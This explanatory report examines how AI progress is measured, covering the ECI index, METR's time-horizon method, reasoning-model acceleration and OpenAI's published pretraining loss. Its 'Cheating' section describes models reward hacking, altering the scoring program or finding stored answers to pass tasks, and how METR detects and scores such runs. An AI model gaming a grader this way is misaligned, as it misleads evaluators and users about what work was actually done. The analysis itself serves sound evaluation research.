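At Anthropic, both the gap between generations and the yearly rate of improvement have grown. Its largest models from three successive series scored 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024), 143.0 (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) and 161.6 (Claude Opus 5, July 2026). The gaps of 16.5 and 18.6 points equal about 13 and 16 points a year. The shrinking gap at OpenAI is therefore due more to when the company chose to use a new version number than to the technology.

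The gap between two models' scores can also differ from how large the improvement seems to users. Many users found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But when Ho and colleagues extended their fit to include models from before 2023, they estimated scores of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, which makes the later step about 1.6 times as large. Users were possibly less impressed because OpenAI had released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they were already used to most of the improvement. Ho and colleagues caution that the estimates for the early models rest on little data, and the difference between the two steps could be partly an artefact.

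### Faster growth since 2024

The *Rosetta Stone* paper fitted its statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The best models' capability scores rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. Progress in the year after September 2024 was slightly faster than a straight line through the earlier record-setting models would have predicted.

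To look for acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and let the computer choose its date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later line was at least twice as steep as the earlier one. They first tried the method on simulated histories in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months.

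The method also raised many false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

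In the real data, the break came in April 2024, and growth was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, narrowly missing the paper's threshold. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7.

Later analyses of the ECI found similar results. Epoch AI estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, but warned that the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. It noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found a break in the trend when reasoning models arrived, both in the ECI and in some of the other measures. These analyses share a lot of data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

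In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The scores of the best non-reasoning models rose 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Those of the best reasoning models have risen 14 points a year since o1-mini in September 2024. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, so the arrival of reasoning models brought a jump as well as faster growth. This may be why the earlier method placed the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That method required the two lines to meet, so it could only account for the jump by starting the steeper line early.

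The acceleration factor also depends on the method. The separate lines give about 2.2, compared with 1.95 in the *Rosetta Stone* paper and 1.7 in its longer series. All three estimates support the conclusion that progress became markedly faster during 2024, but they vary too much to establish precisely how much faster.

Up to the summer of 2026, the index showed no second acceleration. The best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150.0 for GPT-5 in eleven months, and then to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in another ten, a rate of almost 15 points a year in both periods. Astra's score of 166 was also close to the trend value of 165.3 for the start of September.

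Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to reconcile with a constant pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that it had set a record of 174, higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. That trend gives 168 for the date of their report, with a 90% prediction interval that extends up to 174. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose by at least 19 points a year. Even if the trend has not changed, a new record should score 174 or more about one time in twenty, and one model is not enough to establish a new rate. Still, Fable 5.2 is the strongest sign on this index that the pace may have increased again.

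### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year, according to an analysis by Jaeho Lee reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead was o1's, at just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Many of these changes in the lead were between models from the same company. In Epoch AI's September table, 13 reasoning models set a record on release. Ten of them were from OpenAI, and the lead passed from one company to another only five times. The website Globaia, which uses a later edition of the data and starts with GPT-4, counts 12 changes between companies.

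Many of the margins are also much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although each model's 90% interval is more than six points wide. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about two points in seven weeks, while the interval for a recent leading model typically extends about three points in each direction. The ranking of the leading models at any moment is therefore uncertain, even when the trend over a year or two is clear.

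Frequent changes at the top do not necessarily mean faster progress. If the best score rises at a constant rate and the number of competitors doubles, the lead will change more often and by smaller amounts. As the number of competitors grows, it also becomes more likely that one of them sets a record partly by luck, which makes the frontier appear to grow slightly faster than it does.

### Skills that one number hides

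A single capability score assumes that a better model is better at everything. This assumption predicts benchmark results reasonably well. Ho and colleagues report that the formula explained on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software in SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models identify the country in which a photograph was taken, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

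Ho and colleagues also describe an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who used almost the same data and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The larger one resembled general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", because models that rank high on it, like many Claude models, are good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the subject. Lee calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. On the overall index, Astra led by 166 to 164. The better model for a customer may therefore depend on which skill they need, and it may not be the one with the higher overall score.

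The assumption of a single ability fits even less well when models are compared with people. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions almost impossible, whereas many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both. An index could replace *C* with several abilities, such as abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools and older question-answering tests, and let each benchmark depend on them in different proportions. But most models have been tested on only a small share of the benchmarks, and with so few scores, many different combinations of abilities explain the results equally well. Analysts then have to add assumptions, such as that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. Such an assumption would partly build in the progress that the index is supposed to measure.

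The overall rate of progress is an average weighted by whichever benchmarks happen to exist. Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without adding any information. To test how much the selection matters, they re-estimated the growth rate 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The rate usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, so no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend. This test cannot reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as a shortage of realistic work.

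Changing the mix of tests can change how the latest models compare with the trend. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic's Mythos model of spring 2026 was well ahead of trend on the AECI but roughly on trend in outside estimates of its ECI score. Todd guesses that the AECI includes more coding and agent tasks.

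### Tuning to the tests

Companies know which benchmarks the public watches and could raise their scores on those without improving their models more generally. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by splitting recent benchmarks into two groups, nine for which at least one leading company had published its results and ten for which none had. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group.

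Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies report, equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress at the paper's overall rate. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers shuffled the benchmarks into random groups and repeated the calculation. Random groups produced a difference at least as large about 22% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant.

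Nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The test would also miss tuning that raises scores in both groups, which could happen if a company trained its models on material resembling an unreported benchmark. Tuning would inflate the growth rate only if its effect has increased; if every generation gained about three points from it, the rate would be unaffected. The test compared score levels, not changes over time, and covered models only up to November 2025, so it can't rule out that a growing share of recent gains comes from tuning. Still, tuning on the scale the test found would be far too small to account for the 24-point rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

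Faulty questions, by contrast, tend to make the ECI underrate the strongest models. Stanford University's institute for AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of the mathematics questions in MMLU to 42% of the questions in GSM8K. The ECI formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would approach 100%, so it treats points lost to faulty questions as a lack of ability. Results from other benchmarks partly correct for this.

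### Old scores that move

All the scores come from one calculation, so any new result can change the scores of models released years earlier. The table compares earlier published scores with those in the September 2026 edition. The earlier scores for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and the other earlier scores come from Epoch AI.

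| Model | Earlier score | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.6 | 144.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 | 161.6 |

Some of the changes in score don't reflect new evidence about the models. The older Epoch AI edition scored each effort setting separately, and the table shows the highest, whereas the newer edition has one score per model. Epoch AI also switched to the Bayesian calculation during 2026. Other changes come from new benchmarks, whose difficulty is uncertain at first. Almost every model does badly on a new benchmark, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method then overestimates its difficulty. As better models arrive, the estimated difficulty changes, and so do the scores of every model that took the test.

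These shifts matter most for comparisons between neighbouring generations. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, so the rise in o3's score halved the gap between the two models, from 5.8 points to 2.9, though neither model had changed. The effect on longer comparisons is smaller but still noticeable. Globaia's later edition of the data puts GPT-4 at 122, which would raise OpenAI's average rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 9.9 to 11.7 points a year. With Astra's score unchanged, improvement in the next period would be 1.3 times as fast as in this one, rather than 1.5 times.

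## Measuring progress by the length of task a model can finish

Unlike ECI points, which mean nothing outside the index, METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is about an hour. The scale has no maximum because tasks can be of any length, but the best models reached the limit of METR's set of tasks in the spring of 2026.

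### From task times to a horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest resemble looking up a fact, and the hardest take an expert more than a working day. A program scores every result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation finds out how long a task takes by hiring professionals to do it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

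METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

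The people METR hires start each task without prior context, as a new freelancer would. An employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon probably corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work. The time the model takes doesn't affect its horizon. When it succeeds, it is usually several times as fast as a person.

METR runs the model in a harness, six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates its success to human time:

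ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is 50%.

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has log-odds of −0.6 on a two-hour task, a 35% chance of success. An 80% chance requires log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, which the model reaches on tasks 2.31 doublings (1.386/0.6) shorter than its 50% horizon. So its 80% horizon is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. By the same formula, its 99% horizon is 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

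A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the chart does not address reliability. This is a serious objection to treating the horizon as the length of work a business could hand over to a model, but it has less force against estimates of pace. If the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but lags behind it. In the example, the lag is 2.31 doublings, or about nine months if horizons double every four months.

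The slope varies between models, however. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. These figures imply a slope of 0.4. Some of the variation is probably noise, because Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR result that a single slope for all models predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each.

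### The seven-month trend and its revision

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. On 170 tasks, the length of task that leading models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR estimates these lengths without using the models' release dates, so the method does not build in the steady growth. The paper predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks, or about 167 working hours, requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 52 months at seven months each.

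In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed its testing software, which made little difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

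| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the longest series on the new suite still uses those models' old values. For models since 2023, METR describes progress as 20% more rapid on the new suite than on the old one. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, which means about 26% more doublings a year.

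The change of tasks raised the measured pace by lowering the horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the 877 days between their releases, the horizon doubled every 187 days on the old suite and every 148 days on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A reasonable choice of tasks can therefore change the measured pace by about a quarter.

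The difference between the starting years is larger and appears on both suites. It also matches the break that Epoch AI found in the ECI during 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

### One laboratory's models

The January table includes three Anthropic models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 |
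| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The horizon grew 5.3-fold in the 273 days between the first model and the last, which is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. The pace was nearly constant, with a doubling time of about 116 days from the first model to the middle one and 112 days from the middle one to the last.

The 113-day doubling time is a rough estimate. It comes from a line through two points, which always fits perfectly and so gives no indication of its error. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon were at the top of its interval and Opus 4.5's at the bottom, the doubling time would be 400 days; in the reverse case, it would be 61 days. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because both models were tested on the same tasks and an unusual selection of tasks would tend to move both horizons in the same direction.

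The comparison also mixes tiers, since Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier and Opus is a larger one. Within the Sonnet tier, the horizon on METR's original suite rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven months later, a doubling time of about 193 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 on the same suite, the doubling time was 115 days. Customers who stayed with the middle tier therefore saw much slower progress than those who followed the company's best model.

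### How errors in human times affect the pace

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. METR also averages only successful attempts, which favours fast workers. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

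The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, so the number of doublings between any two models stays the same.

An error in the listed task times that grows with task length would distort the measured pace of progress. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, so that a task listed at eight hours would take an average professional sixteen, while the times for one-minute tasks are correct. The listed range of one minute to eight hours covers 8.9 doublings, but the true range would cover 9.9, so progress across it would be about 11% faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

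Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion, which comes from METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all models, and allowed each task to be harder or easier than its length suggests. Their version predicted unseen results better than METR's. The curve mostly stays close to the straight line but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

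This affects the short doubling time for models since 2024. In METR's comparison of its two testing systems, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 57 minutes. That is about 3.5 doublings in 287 days, or one every 82 days. But about 2.6 of those doublings were between five and 30 minutes, where each doubling requires little extra ability. Progress in 2024 was therefore probably slower than it looks on METR's chart, and the later growth, from one hour to many, is more impressive by comparison. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

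### The ceiling

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can solve and harder ones that it can't. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of eight-hour tasks and the suite contains almost nothing longer. Its curve would reach 50% at 28 hours if the slope were 0.6, and at 54 hours if the slope were 0.4. METR would have to estimate the slope from results on shorter tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the horizon estimate by many hours.

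METR's suite already had few long tasks when Time Horizon 1.1 came out, with only 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those. The added tasks did help lower the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. But METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Timothy B. Lee pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model's horizon could therefore have been anywhere from no longer than GPT-5.2's to about eleven times as long.

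The statistical method also matters more here. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, but the estimate fell to 12 hours after METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation on 3 March 2026. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the numbers in a fitted formula from becoming extreme. If it makes the curve too flat for a model that passes nearly every task, the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and the horizon is overestimated.

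On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. The chart could therefore show that a new model exceeded 16 hours, but not by how much.

Marcus argues that this worry is a red herring, because a standard of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room to measure improvement on the same tasks. A higher standard would keep the measure working for longer, but it would shift measurement to shorter tasks, where the suite has many more results, and would not show how the models perform on projects that last a week or a month.

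### Cheating

A model can pass an automatically scored task without doing it, for instance by altering the scoring program or finding the stored answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the records of its runs for signs of it. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. When METR revised its task suite, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on.

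Any rule for scoring cheating affects the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, leaving out the three cheating runs gives 57%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. If these results alone determined the horizon, and the slope were 0.4, the horizon would be about 8, 26 or 70 hours, respectively.

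Counting cheating as failure is appropriate when the question is whether a user would get usable work, but it can understate ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly. Excluding those runs avoids assuming the model would have failed, but it can bias the result if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve. Whichever rule METR uses, the apparent pace will change if newer models cheat more or less often than older ones. The problem is worst near the ceiling of what the tasks can measure, where each estimate depends on only a few tasks.

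### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

Critics have objected to the nature of the tasks as well as their length. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of them extremely unrealistic, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program scores each task, none involves other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that METR based its human completion times on a small and biased sample of its peers.

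METR's follow-up studies support part of this criticism. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. One can therefore infer little about a model's horizon in other fields from its horizon on software tasks, even if both are growing at the same rate.

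*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. It uses a second scale, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Its full title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

The suite now includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The clearest gains are in coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a program can check the answer. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder because it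 may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

METR included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers marked the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models' evaluation designs have improved, but their absolute level is still low. METR had judged the models' work "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Yet METR's staff reportedly considered none of the AI-written designs useful. Both judgments can be right only if a design can clear the bar and still not be worth using. A doubling time can't be calculated from verbal grades, and one type of task graded by one organisation's staff is not enough to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain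 difficult to establish.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. The results do not refute the exponential trend, but they suggest that it supports claims only about self-contained tasks with a checkable result.

### Converting ECI points into horizons

The ECI can still distinguish between models that are too strong for METR's old suite, so forecasters have used it to extend the horizon chart. They convert ECI scores to horizons with the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Under that formula, a gain of 14 ECI points multiplies the horizon by almost nine, so the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points.

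The rule of one doubling in time horizon per 4.5 ECI points is roughly right for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their ECI scores differ by 23.8 points, which implies 5.3 doublings. On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or 5.9 doublings. One doubling per 4.0 points would fit this pair better.

The conversion also translates the ECI's growth rates, about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after, into doubling times of about 205 and 110 days. These are close to METR's figures for the longest series and for recent models. The agreement is only partly independent evidence, because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's horizons, but the near-doubling of the growth rate comes from the ECI.

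Beyond 16 hours, small differences in the rule produce very different horizons, all of them estimated rather than measured. GPT-6 Astra is 16 ECI points ahead of GPT-5, which implies a horizon of 42 hours if the horizon doubles every 4.5 points and 57 hours if it doubles every 4.0. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points ahead of GPT-5, so the same two rules give about 144 and 228 hours, or three and a half to six working weeks.

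Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports that criticism, reporting that OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Conversions from the ECI are more useful for checking whether the pace has changed than for predicting what a model can do in an office.

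*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the time horizons of recent models were doubling every three and a half months, and projected a slowdown to the old seven-month doubling by the end of 2026. At about 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that slowdown would mean a gain of less than 8 points a year. The best score has been rising about twice as fast, so there is no sign of the slowdown in the index.

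### Base models multiplied by reasoning

A steady exponential trend can result from a series of separate advances, each of which eventually runs out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose this as an explanation for METR's curve. They divide ability into two parts and multiply them:

*h* = γ₁ × *B* × (1 + γ₂ × *R*)

*B* is the quality of the base model and *R* is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that developers have not trained to reason. Each part follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point halfway up and then levels off. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. On this account, progress in base models was already slowing when reasoning arrived in late 2024 and kept the overall trend going, and growth will stop once reasoning levels off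 too unless researchers find another source of improvement.

Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data and found an inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. They also fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons, which put the inflection point in June 2025, before they published.

The single sigmoid followed the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But measuring error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to a few recent models with long horizons. Predicting two minutes when the horizon is four hardly affects the result, while predicting 100 minutes when it is 200 dominates it. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where these two errors are equal. Ge and colleagues accept that the methods optimise different quantities and that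 their comparison is not rigorous. They say they aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

Later models have ruled out the single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, which this curve places in June 2025. The best models then had horizons of about 100 minutes on the original suite, so the implied maximum is about 200 minutes. Time Horizon 1.1 gives recent models higher values. It raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and the same increase would bring the maximum to about 310 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is more than twice that maximum, although the lower end of its interval is slightly below the maximum. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more is at least three times the maximum.

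The two-part version is harder to test because it allows rapid growth until June 2026. After its inflection point, each part can at most double, so the horizon's total remaining growth would be less than two doublings. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the best ECI score rose from 162.5 to 174, equivalent to about 2.6 doublings. If Fable 5.2's true score were three points lower, the gain would be 1.9 doublings, within the limit. The evidence is indirect and depends on one model, but it counts against the predicted plateau, as does METR's finding in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

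The idea that reasoning caused much of the recent growth has held up better. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the horizon, apparently because of reasoning models. Neither this result nor Ge and colleagues' formula shows that the gain from reasoning happens only once. Developers can keep improving how they train models to reason, and may combine that training with other advances.

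Ge and colleagues could account for further growth by adding a third part to their formula, such as one for better tool use. Each addition would make the formula fit past data more easily but postpone the plateau it predicts. To use the hypothesis to forecast when growth will stop, researchers need evidence from outside the horizon chart that a particular source of progress is running out.

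## Comparing generations by how well they predict text and code

Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting unseen text, provides evidence about pretraining from outside the horizon chart. Developers also call it cross-entropy loss, or just loss. It measures only the base model, and lower values are better. Laboratories follow it closely but rarely publish it. In November 2026, OpenAI released its figures for models from GPT-3.5 onwards.

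### Calculating the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

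*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three successive correct tokens. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average, *L*, is 0.768. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, or 2.15 here, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over 2.15 tokens at each step.

A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because a program can store probable tokens in fewer bits. At a loss of *L*, the average token takes *L*/ln 2 bits. That is 1.31 bits at a loss of 0.91 and 1.10 bits at 0.76, so the same text would take about 16% less space at the lower loss.

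A model with a lower loss does not always guess correctly more often, a caution that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 45% and some wrong token 50% has a loss of 0.80, even though its top guess is wrong every time. A second model gives the correct token 90% four times out of five and 1% the fifth time. Its top guess is right 80% of the time, but its loss is 1.01 because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. Real models seldom differ this oddly, and successive generations usually improve in both loss and accuracy.

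### Scaling laws

Loss became a central measure because it falls predictably as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that it followed a power law as they increased model size, training data or computing power. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with an explicit floor and concluded that the large models of the time had seen too little text for their size. If a developer divides computing power sensibly between model size and data, the relationship has the form

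*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *kC*^(−α)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, and *k* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *L*∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, and the rest of the loss is reducible. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a programmer could reasonably name a variable "total" or "sum", and no model can reliably predict which.

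The 2022 study implies an α of about 0.15. At that value, ten times as much computing power removes 29% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times as much removes half. Better training methods can also lower the loss without extra computing power.

### OpenAI's published series

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, chose this measure because the company now relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The table shows three of the values he gave, with the perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token calculated from each.

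| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Small differences between these probabilities compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage of this code about 3.3 million (*e*^15) times the probability that GPT-4 assigns it.

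Pachocki associates each level with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason productively step by step, which prompted OpenAI to train later models to do so. Below 0.8, models gained what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model at 0.76.

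He concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi argues that although loss and mathematical skill clearly improved together, this doesn't show that the lower loss caused the breakthrough, because almost everything about these models improves over time. Post-training may also have changed between the two models.

The series falls steeply in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, report a fit of two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased model that OpenAI also plotted.

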